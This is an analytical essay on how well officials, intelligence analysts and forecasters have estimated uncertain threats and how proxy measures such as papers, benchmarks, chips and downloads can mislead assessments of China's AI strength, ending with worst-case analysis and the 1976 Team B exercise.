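*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) reports the largest public test of national security officials' calibration. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries took surveys at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College and two similar schools in Canada and Norway. About three-quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In each survey, the officials estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. They made 63,130 estimates in total.

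The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their mean Brier score was 0.280, so the average official would have done better by answering 50 percent to every question.

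The officials knew something, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But their overconfidence canceled out the benefit of that knowledge, and 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. Answering in words instead of numbers didn't help much. When Friedman had some officials use the vocabulary of American intelligence reports, the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time.

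A little training improved the scores. Friedman had a random group of officials first read about how overconfident earlier participants had been, which took two minutes on average. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials. That is still worse than 0.250, and 91 percent of the improvement came from giving more cautious answers, so the result doesn't show that the officials got better at telling true statements from false ones. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

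### Believing whatever the question suggests

The officials were further off when they thought a statement was true than when they thought it was false. Their estimates were off by 33 percentage points when they said 90 percent, and by 22 points when they said 10 percent. The wording of the questions could have caused this, so Friedman ran an experiment. Half the officials might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 questions, the sum averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent on 244 of them.

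Friedman calls this a bias toward false positives, meaning a tendency to believe false statements whether or not they describe a threat. The experiment shows that officials lean toward whatever claim they are asked to judge. An official asked whether China will overtake the United States in AI by 2028 will tend to overrate that possibility, while one asked whether the American lead will last will tend to overrate the lead. Governments mostly ask about dangers, so the bias probably produces more false alarms than false reassurance. It is fairly small, adding about five points to each answer if it splits evenly between the two versions of the question.

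Friedman recommends spreading the probability over several explanations instead of asking about one. His example of the harm that asking about one can do is the American judgment in 2002 that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets, and there was evidence for that explanation too at the time. For a large new Chinese data center, an analyst could divide 100 percent among training a frontier model, serving customers, military work and standing half empty.

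Friedman acknowledges that officials put less effort into a questionnaire than into a real decision, so these surveys measure quick intuition rather than finished analysis. But he argues that first impressions influence later analysis, and that leaders often act on intuition anyway. Senior members of the George W. Bush administration, for instance, assumed that the American military could easily stabilize Iraq and made little systematic effort to check. His argument is a good reason to worry about ministers' judgment, but it applies less to an intelligence agency that spends a month on an estimate.

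### What finished intelligence looks like

Canadian intelligence analysts did far better than Friedman's officials. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts assigned numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, and two outside experts later determined what had happened. In 94 percent of cases, the analysts' probabilities were on the correct side of 50 percent, and their mean Brier score was 0.074.

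The score can be split into parts that show where it came from:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

If the analysts had given every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, they would have scored 0.240. Their ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't lowered the score by 0.182, and poor calibration raised it by only 0.016. The miscalibration was mainly underconfidence. To correct it, Mandel and Barnes would have changed the analysts' 75 percent forecasts to 90 percent. When the same researchers scored another 2,013 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they again found very good calibration and some underconfidence.

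Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains the caution. Analysts have to defend each forecast to a manager and then to skeptical readers, and they were most underconfident about the questions that mattered most to policy. Another likely reason is that the Canadians wrote their own forecasts, while Friedman's officials had to respond to statements they were given. About 16 percent of the Canadian forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" without a number. Counting each of these as a 50 percent forecast would raise the mean score to 0.097, which is still very good.

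The Canadian forecasts may also have been easier. One example gave a 10 percent chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and few countries start a war in any given six months. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. But the Canadians were more underconfident on their harder forecasts, so easy questions can't fully explain their underconfidence.

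American intelligence analysts have a more mixed record. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner studied 99 of their forecasts on various subjects, and Friedman summarizes the result as overconfidence in some areas, underconfidence in others and poor calibration overall. Some of the error may come from how the forecasts were interpreted, because the original reports expressed likelihood in words and other analysts had to convert those words into probabilities.

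Anyone who uses these estimates needs to know which kind of judgment they have. Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to treat the chance as closer to 60 percent than to 90. This advice is sensible for an official's hunch about Chinese AI, but it would have made the Canadian forecasts worse. Mandel and Barnes likewise warn other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction used on the Canadian ones.

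### Why nuclear programs are the closest comparison

None of the research so far deals specifically with technology. Miller (2021) comes closest in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, which scores 199 American judgments, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether foreign countries wanted nuclear weapons or would seek them. Nearly 80 percent were right overall, but the earliest were very poor. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* puts accuracy at about 39 percent in 1957, 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960.

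The early analysts were very overconfident. In 1957 and 1958 they were certain 14 times that a country had or would have nuclear ambitions, and they were right 6 times. From 1960 to 1966 they were certain 31 times and right in 29 of them. In most of the early mistakes, analysts wrongly expected a country to want the bomb. The countries they misjudged repeatedly were Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany, nearly all of them American allies. On China, analysts were right 13 times out of 15 over the whole period. The record is therefore stronger evidence that analysts overestimated how many countries wanted a new weapon than that they exaggerated an enemy's ambitions.

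These judgments resemble judgments of foreign AI because they concern what a government intends to do with a technology that also has civilian uses. A reactor can make electricity or help to make a bomb, much as a data center can serve factories or train a frontier model. Photographs often can't show which use a government intends. American satellites photographed India's nuclear facilities, but the pictures were little help in judging whether India would build a bomb. The estimates also normally had a ten-year horizon, closer to the time scale of AGI forecasts than the Canadians' horizon of about a year.

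Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. Accuracy improved most for countries they had identified as intelligence targets in 1958, where the Brier score fell from 0.520 to 0.065. He also considers other explanations. Accuracy had improved before President Kennedy gave nuclear proliferation more attention, and the new Corona spy satellites mostly photographed different countries. The share of judgments too vague to score was slightly higher in the 1950s, so analysts didn't improve their scores by becoming vaguer. Still, the poor results come from only 43 judgments in two years, and one mistaken assumption, such as that most countries able to build a bomb would want one, could have made many of them wrong.

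Expertise also seems to help with this type of question. *Long range subjective probability* examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but not border changes.

Analysts will probably find it harder to learn from their mistakes with AI. A nuclear test is hard to mistake for anything else, but people may argue for years over whether a machine counts as AGI. American nuclear analysts could also compare their judgments of more than 30 countries and notice that they kept making the same mistake. With AI, analysts are mostly judging one country, so they have fewer chances to find a pattern in their errors.

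### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have often been too low. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the questions whose answers are now known. One question asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. For a single event that happens, those probabilities earn Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

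The same forecasters also underestimated progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four results, superforecasters had given what happened an average chance of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. The four misses are not independent, because better language models raised all the scores. The forecasters also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to get cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

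Later forecasts, covering shorter periods and made by people closer to the field, have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews predictions by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exact on very hard mathematics problems (40 percent forecast, 40.7 actual) and on open-ended machine learning tasks. It was too high on a test of fixing software (88 percent forecast, 80.9 actual) and too low on a test of hacking (62 percent forecast, 82 actual). People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

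These enthusiasts were most wrong about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. So someone who predicts test scores well may still misjudge how quickly a rival's economy or public will respond to AI, and that matters to a government at least as much as the scores do.

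A long deadline can make a forecast look better than it was. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of 277 experts, the median forecast was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, even though AI did so 14 years before the deadline. The survey also asked about 2027, which is a better test of whether the experts anticipated it.

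Some measures may also become unreliable before anyone can score the forecasts. By May 2026, the length of the software tasks AI can complete had nearly reached the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast for December. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates of this length above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

### Predictions about China

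Few dated predictions about Chinese AI come with a probability, so most can't be given Brier scores, but some have been clearly right or wrong. RAND's 2025 commentary was too optimistic about China when it said that Chinese models would "likely" catch up that year. The State of AI Report also predicted in 2025 that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard. In 2026, State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead* reported that Chinese models had entered the top five on one of the best-known leaderboards but none had reached first place. Zhipu's founder forecast that China would match Anthropic's best model by the end of 2026, which is still a few weeks away.

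Leopold Aschenbrenner made the opposite mistake. In his June 2024 essay he predicted that openly released models would fade and that secret methods would give the United States a lasting advantage. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks this as his one clear error, because open Chinese models were only three to six months behind the best American ones. A commenter objected that the American lead is still real and that investors are paying heavily for it. That is a fair defense of the claim that America has an advantage, but the prediction that open models would fade was wrong. The scorecard finds Aschenbrenner on track about spending, computing power and the abilities of new models, so he predicted the technology better than he predicted who would have it.

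By Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have stayed months behind American ones since 2023. A forecast that the gap would stay about the same would have been more accurate than RAND's or Aschenbrenner's. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that assumed no change. The same rule would have failed for the models' capabilities, which improved enormously in both countries. An analyst can therefore expect very fast progress in AI but little change in who is ahead. The rule is unreliable over long periods, though, since experts who put the American lead at three years in 2022 would have been wrong to expect it to last.

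### Do experts expect too little while officials believe too much?

The evidence about AI is more direct for forecasters than for officials. In 2022, AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress, and some results have since arrived earlier than the panel surveyed in 2025 and 2026 expected. Friedman's surveys show that officials are too ready to accept claims about military, economic and political affairs in general, but they don't show whether the same is true of claims about Chinese AI.

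Nobody seems to have asked both groups the same questions about AI, so the difference may come from the questions rather than the people. The superforecasters were also given a claim to judge, that AI would win a mathematics gold medal, and they rejected it much too firmly. Both groups were overconfident, the officials that statements were true and the superforecasters that AI would not improve so fast.

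If both errors occur in one government, they could offset each other and go unnoticed. Suppose the evidence supports a 40 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2040 and a 30 percent chance that Beijing would then commit to building it, for a combined chance of 12 percent. If an expert put the first chance at 20 percent and an official put the second at 60 percent, their combined estimate would also be 12 percent. That estimate would look reasonable, but the government would worry too much about Beijing's intentions and prepare too little for AGI built by anybody else.

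An intelligence agency could measure its own analysts' calibration with little effort. Friedman needed about 20 minutes per group to process a survey and give participants their results. Before CAISI next tests a Chinese model, for example, an agency could ask its analysts for the chance that the model will complete at least 20 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, and score their answers when the results come out. American agencies have traditionally resisted keeping systematic records of their accuracy, arguing that the results could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

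## Which measures of national AI strength mislead?

Mandel and Barnes could score the Canadian forecasts because anyone could see later whether a war had begun. Nobody can observe a country's strength in AI that directly, so analysts use proxy indicators, which are things they can count, such as papers or chips. Even an accurate proxy can mislead people who think it shows more than it does.

### Papers, patents and graduates

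In 2020 the political scientist Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, used most of the popular proxies for national AI strength in one essay, the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* They wrote that China had filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018, was about to lead in the most-cited 10% of AI papers, and graduated 185,000 computer scientists a year to America's 65,000. They called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" on course to overtake the United States within a decade.

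That decade isn't over, so the forecast could still come true. But by Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, which was hard to predict from the counts. Allison and Schmidt did note that not all patents are equal and that China was behind in breakthrough papers, which was probably the more useful sign.

Patent counts depend partly on what officials reward, and Chinese local governments subsidized filings for years. Paper counts miss research that companies keep secret, so a country could appear to decline when its best researchers leave universities for AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index still showed China ahead in both patents and publications, while the United States had the strongest models.

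Even a single proxy, such as published papers, can favor either country depending on what is counted. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told the Senate intelligence committee that claims of a Chinese lead in elite AI research usually rely on journal papers, although conference papers are a better guide in such a fast-moving field. American researchers had published more conference papers over the previous decade, and other researchers cited them more (Ding, 2023, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*). Ding also found that 159 universities in the United States and 29 in China had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. China trails by more than five to one on this measure, although it leads by nearly three to one in graduates. Ding's count is crude too, since a university with one such researcher counts as much as one with a hundred.

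### Government spending

In the late 2010s many Americans believed that the Chinese government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. One widely repeated figure was $70 billion by 2020. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown's CSET checked such claims in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019). They used Chinese budget information to estimate that public spending on AI research and development in 2018 was between about $2 billion and $8.4 billion, similar in scale to American government plans. They had only low to moderate confidence in that range, but were more confident that the true figure was not in the tens of billions.

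Analysts who add up spending announcements can easily overestimate the total. A city may promise money over ten years, or announce an investment fund that never raises the full amount. Even an accurate figure for public research spending would leave out what companies spend, such as Alibaba's planned $53 billion.

### Where the 3 percent came from

China Daily credited its figure of "around 3 percent" to Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) gave the scores behind it. On LiveBench, a test made up of questions, puzzles and other tasks, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4:

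(83.4 − 81.1) / 83.4 ≈ 0.028, or about 3 percent

The gap between the same scores looks larger when measured by failures. If the scores are the share of tasks each model gets right, DeepSeek's model fails on 18.9 percent of tasks and Anthropic's on 16.6 percent, so DeepSeek's fails about 14 percent more often. A company that has to pay someone to fix each mistake would care more about the gap in failures than the gap in scores.

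The figure also compares only the best model from each country. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and just three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst, warned that such rankings change.

Stanford reported in April that the U.S. led China in AI model performance by 2.7 percent, according to Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg put the gap at 9 percent in May, though China had not suddenly fallen behind. Stanford used Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Only the differences between Arena scores are meaningful. Suppose the top model has 1,500 points and its rival 1,460, a gap of 2.7 percent. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6 percent, but voters would still prefer the leading model about 56 percent of the time.

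### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same benchmarks, and the gap between their scores depended heavily on the benchmark (CAISI, 2026).

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3% |
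| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 6% |
| Fixing real software | 81% | 74% | 9% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 42% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (DeepSeek's score partly estimated) | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Someone could honestly report any of these shortfalls as "the gap." The small ones come mostly from tests on which both models get nearly everything right, and such tests cannot measure ability beyond their hardest questions.

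CAISI deals with this by using item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and looks for the values that best fit all the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then rescales ability so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and 99.6 percent of the time on an easier task that V4 Pro solves 95 percent of the time. The same difference in ability can therefore produce a gap in success rates of 43 percentage points or of less than five, depending on how hard the task is.

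A better formula can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Many benchmarks were meant to test something, such as reasoning, that their makers had not clearly defined. Only 16 percent of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. In one of the paper's examples, exams that ban calculators use convenient numbers, so a model that does well on these exams may still struggle with awkward numbers.

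Readers who compare scores without a statistical test can mistake noise for a lead. On one mathematics test, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the Chinese model 97.8 percent and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview 95.0 percent, plus or minus 3.5 points. The 2.8-point gap is smaller than that margin, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is better at mathematics.

Results also depend on who chooses the tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind the best American models on the tests DeepSeek chose, and about eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI works for one side of the rivalry, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results. Similarly, Moonshot AI published 35 results for Kimi K3 in July, and the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). In the British and American hacking tests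 a week later, it scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

### How many months behind?

The gap between American and Chinese models is easier to interpret in months than in percentages. An analyst finds the American model that a new Chinese one matches and counts the months between their releases. CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind because it matched GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about six months behind overall, matching an American model from December, and about four months behind in hacking, matching one from February.

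Epoch AI's seven-month average is similar, although it comes from different tests and the lag has ranged from four to 14 months. The gap has probably been below that average this year. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months, which is less than Epoch AI has ever measured.

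However, a lag in months can shrink without the follower getting closer in capability. In Epoch AI's comparison, the four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on its index, or 2 points a month. If the leaders sped up to 4 points a month, a model that stayed 8 points behind would soon be two months behind. An official might take the shorter lag as good news for China, even though the gap in points had not changed.

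All these estimates also jump when a company releases a model. On 26 October 2026, Park (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the top American model on Artificial Analysis's index. By 4 December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New American models or changes to the index could explain the difference. In late November, less than eight weeks after Bloomberg's record low, Tom's Hardware warned in a headline that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

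### Chips and data centers

Hardware and test scores give very different impressions of a country's AI strength. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. They left one zone at Horinger out of the comparison because satellite images showed too little cooling equipment there for powerful AI chips. Water vapor above a tower and the blurred colors of moving fans suggested that other buildings were running.

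The Chinese site at Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. The 90 percent interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the share could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 percent, even if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact.

The 3 percent gap in scores and the 7 percent share of hardware can both be right. Developers usually need several times more compute for each further gain in performance, so a model trained on much less can come close to the leader. A follower can also reuse published methods or train on the leader's output. Hardware also limits how many copies of a finished model can run at once. If two countries had equally good models and one had 14 times the compute, it could run about 14 times as many AI agents. But neither figure measures a whole country, since the first compares two models and the second compares two sites.

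National hardware figures differ even more. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-center capacity in China and 56 in the United States (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*). It also notes that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. In the dataset used by *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States has 75 percent of the computing performance and China has 15 percent. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

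| What analysts compared | China's figure as a share of the American one |
|---|---|
| Electrical capacity of all data centers | At least 43% |
| Performance of known AI supercomputers | 20% |
| AI computing at Horinger and Colossus 2 | 7% |
| Computing power made by Huawei and Nvidia | 4% |

The first comparison overstates China's strength because it includes data centers that do ordinary work such as storing email, and leaves out how much computing each chip does per unit of electricity. The last comparison understates China's strength because Nvidia sells to the whole world and some of its chips are in China. The supercomputer figures show where machines are, but a Chinese company can rent machines in other countries.

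Totals based on peak speed also don't account for differences in software. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, so two sites with the same total may do different amounts of useful work.

### Downloads and use

Download counts are a misleading measure of how popular and influential a country's models are, though analysts often use them this way. They leave out closed models, including the strongest American ones. They can also understate the use of open models, since a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it.

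Download counts also don't show which models are best. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was better than earlier open-weight models. Yet a month after its release, it had only a tenth as many downloads on the main model-sharing site as DeepSeek's R1 had a month after its own release. R1 had received worldwide news coverage.

Measures of actual use are better, but they cover only part of the market. China Daily reported that V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, and that it handled about 85 trillion tokens (pieces of text) there in 30 days. OpenRouter's data excludes purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Low prices also attract heavy use, so the ranking may reflect price more than quality.

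It is also unclear whose strength the use of open-weight models represents. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The committee considers this a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. That may be right, but an American company that saves money by using a free Chinese model also becomes more productive.

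### Does spreading AI matter more than inventing it?

Ding argues that most of these measures mislead because they reflect how well a country invents, while its long-term growth depends more on diffusion capacity, its ability to spread a technology through the economy. He cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. Ding thinks analysts overrated Soviet technology after the Second World War because they paid too much attention to invention, and that they were doing the same with China.

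To test this, he separated the invention indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a composite ranking of countries, from the diffusion indicators. Lower numbers mean better ranks.

| Average world rank | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion | 47.2 | 26.9 |

The United States and China were almost level at inventing, but China was 20 places behind at spreading inventions, whether its own or others'. Similarly, more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate.

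Ding's figures also show how much a composite ranking depends on its weights. China is about 11 places behind the United States if his two groups get equal weight, but fewer than four places behind if invention gets 90 percent. There is no agreed way to choose the weights. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* mentions uncertainty about which factors matter most and how they interact. Averaging also treats one strength as a substitute for another, but patents can't replace the chips a country needs to train a model.

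Some of Ding's evidence looks weaker now. His testimony repeated a 2023 judgment that China's language models were "years, not months" behind, but Epoch AI's index has never shown a gap of more than 14 months. He also listed industrial robots among the technologies Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, but by 2026 China led the world in installing them. The AI Plus program that Chan described to Congress also targets the weakness Ding identified. But Ding's prediction that the American lead would last has held so far.

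Adoption rates can mislead too. They suit Ding's question about economic growth, but a country with a lower rate may still have more firms using AI if it has more firms overall. The number of firms using AI may matter more for military power.

The main objection to Ding is that a big enough leap at the frontier could outweigh slow adoption. Suppose, very roughly, that a country's benefit from AI equals the quality of its models times the share of its economy that uses them. A country with models of quality 1.1 and 20 percent adoption gets 0.22, while a rival with models of quality 1.0 and 40 percent adoption gets 0.40. To catch up at those adoption rates, the first country would need models about twice as good as its rival's. That seems unlikely if AI improves gradually and others copy it within months, but it is quite possible if AI begins to improve itself, because such a system could do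 valuable research in a few data centers before most companies had adopted it. Ding partly anticipated this objection when he told the senators that his argument applied less to military power than to growth.

### Why so many counts go wrong

Analysts tend to count what they can see, such as cooling towers in satellite photos, public patents and public download figures. They can't see unreleased models or engineers' know-how. A count of Chinese data centers can mislead the way the CIA's count of Soviet computer centers did.

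People also confuse how much a country has with how fast it is adding more. China installs the most robots each year, but that doesn't show how many it has per worker. The opposite mistake is to treat today's total as permanent. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 by early 2028, but it also finds that the size of the world's largest AI data center has been doubling every seven months. If that continued for 15 months, the record would grow more than fourfold, and Horinger, even with its expansion, would fall from 7 percent of the record to about 3 percent.

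Trends can mislead as well. Bloomberg's gap in scores between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, as The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported, and then to 3 percent after DeepSeek's September release. If that trend continued, China would draw level around the end of the year, but a single strong American model could widen the gap again.

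An indicator can also lose its meaning once people have a reason to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Companies want high scores on famous benchmarks, so they may train their models for those tests. CAISI's results are consistent with this. On a well-known public test of fixing software, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 6 percent lower than Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 27 percent lower. The gap may be larger because developers could not have prepared for PortBench's exact tasks, or because PortBench measures a harder skill.

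Keeping such a test secret protects it but also stops outsiders from checking it. A Chinese official who reads that V4 Pro did badly on PortBench has to trust an American agency's report.

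## When does preparing for the worst case distort an estimate?

An official who doesn't trust any single measure of Chinese AI may decide it is safest to assume the worst. Worst-case analysis bases an estimate or a plan on the most dangerous possibility consistent with the evidence. It is often sensible for planning, but it is a poor way to estimate.

One argument for preparing for the worst case is that intentions can change faster than capabilities. Beijing could quickly decide to race for AGI, while a rival that had relaxed might need years to build the data centers to respond. Analysts may also misjudge what a rival wants. In 1964 American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, partly because they thought it wanted only enough to deter an attack. The actual number was 1,371, according to the CIA's *Estimating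 Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a retrospective by the former arms control negotiator Raymond Garthoff. Even the Air Force, usually the most alarmed of the agencies, had predicted no more than 900.

### How likely does a threat have to be?

The other argument is that missing a real threat may cost much more than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the threat is real. On average, ignoring it costs p × C(miss), and acting on it costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

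p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. A government that followed this rule could be wrong about most of the threats it acted on and still be making good decisions. The rule holds only if acting works and somebody can compare the two harms.

The consequences of being wrong affect what a government should do, but not whether the threat is real. People often forget this. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China has a secret AGI project, and sensibly tells officials to plan as if it did. The officials write the plan, other offices cite it, and a year later people who never saw the 10 percent estimate are talking about the project as a fact.

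The same probability estimate has to inform many decisions, and each has its own threshold for acting. For better satellite monitoring, missing a real project might be 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, so the threshold would be 1 percent. For a crash program that takes over the country's AI companies, the two mistakes might do about the same harm, so the threshold would be 50 percent. If the probability is 10 percent, the minister should pay for the satellites and leave the companies alone. An official who has learned to assume that the project exists would pay for the satellites and take over the companies too.

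Caution can also enter the decision twice. An analyst who believes the chance is 4 percent might report 12 percent to be safe. The minister's threshold for acting is 10 percent, which already allows for the danger of missing a real threat, so the minister acts when the analyst's actual estimate would have been too low to justify it.

### How caution multiplies

An estimate can become extreme even if nobody involved makes an extreme assumption. Imagine five specialists estimating the strength of a hidden Chinese project. They look at its chips, the share of them in use, the efficiency of its methods, the skill of its researchers and the help it gets from stolen work. Each specialist picks a cautiously high figure, one with only a 20 percent chance of being exceeded. If the factors are independent, the chance that all five figures are exceeded is

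0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 0.03 percent

That figure greatly overstates the problem, because a project could also exceed the overall estimate with some very high factors and some ordinary ones. If the factors multiply together and are about equally uncertain, with each following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of exceeding the combined figure is about 3 percent, still far below the 20 percent each specialist had in mind. If each cautious figure is one and a half times the specialist's middle estimate, the combined figure is 7.6 times what the middle estimates would give.

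Real factors may not be independent. A government that gave a secret project its best chips would probably give it good researchers too, which makes the combination more likely than these figures suggest. The specialists could deal with this by estimating the whole range for each factor, combining the ranges, and adding a safety margin only once, when someone decides what to do.

### The Team B exercise

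The best-known attempt to correct American intelligence by examining the worst case more closely took place in 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, made up of business executives, retired officers and other public figures, thought the CIA was underestimating Soviet nuclear forces and asked for outsiders to study the same secret evidence. CIA director William Colby resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed. Two outside panels examined Soviet air defenses and missile accuracy. A third, on Soviet objectives, became famous as Team B.

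Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. His associates were the strategist William Van Cleave, the retired generals Daniel Graham and John Vogt, and Thomas Wolfe of RAND. Five advisers joined them: Paul Nitze, Paul Wolfowitz, Foy Kohler, Seymour Weiss and General Jasper Welch. Their report, since released as CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that the organizers chose people "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat." In *Team B* (1986), Pipes recalls asking officials whether to judge between competing views or argue for one. They told him that if he disagreed with the official estimate, he should make as strong a case as he could.

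Team B had at most 12 weeks to do its work. It concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority in every kind of force, believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might feel strong enough within ten years to challenge the West directly. It accused the CIA of mirror imaging because its analysts assumed that Soviet leaders accepted mutual assured destruction, the American idea that nuclear weapons are useful only for deterrence because each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

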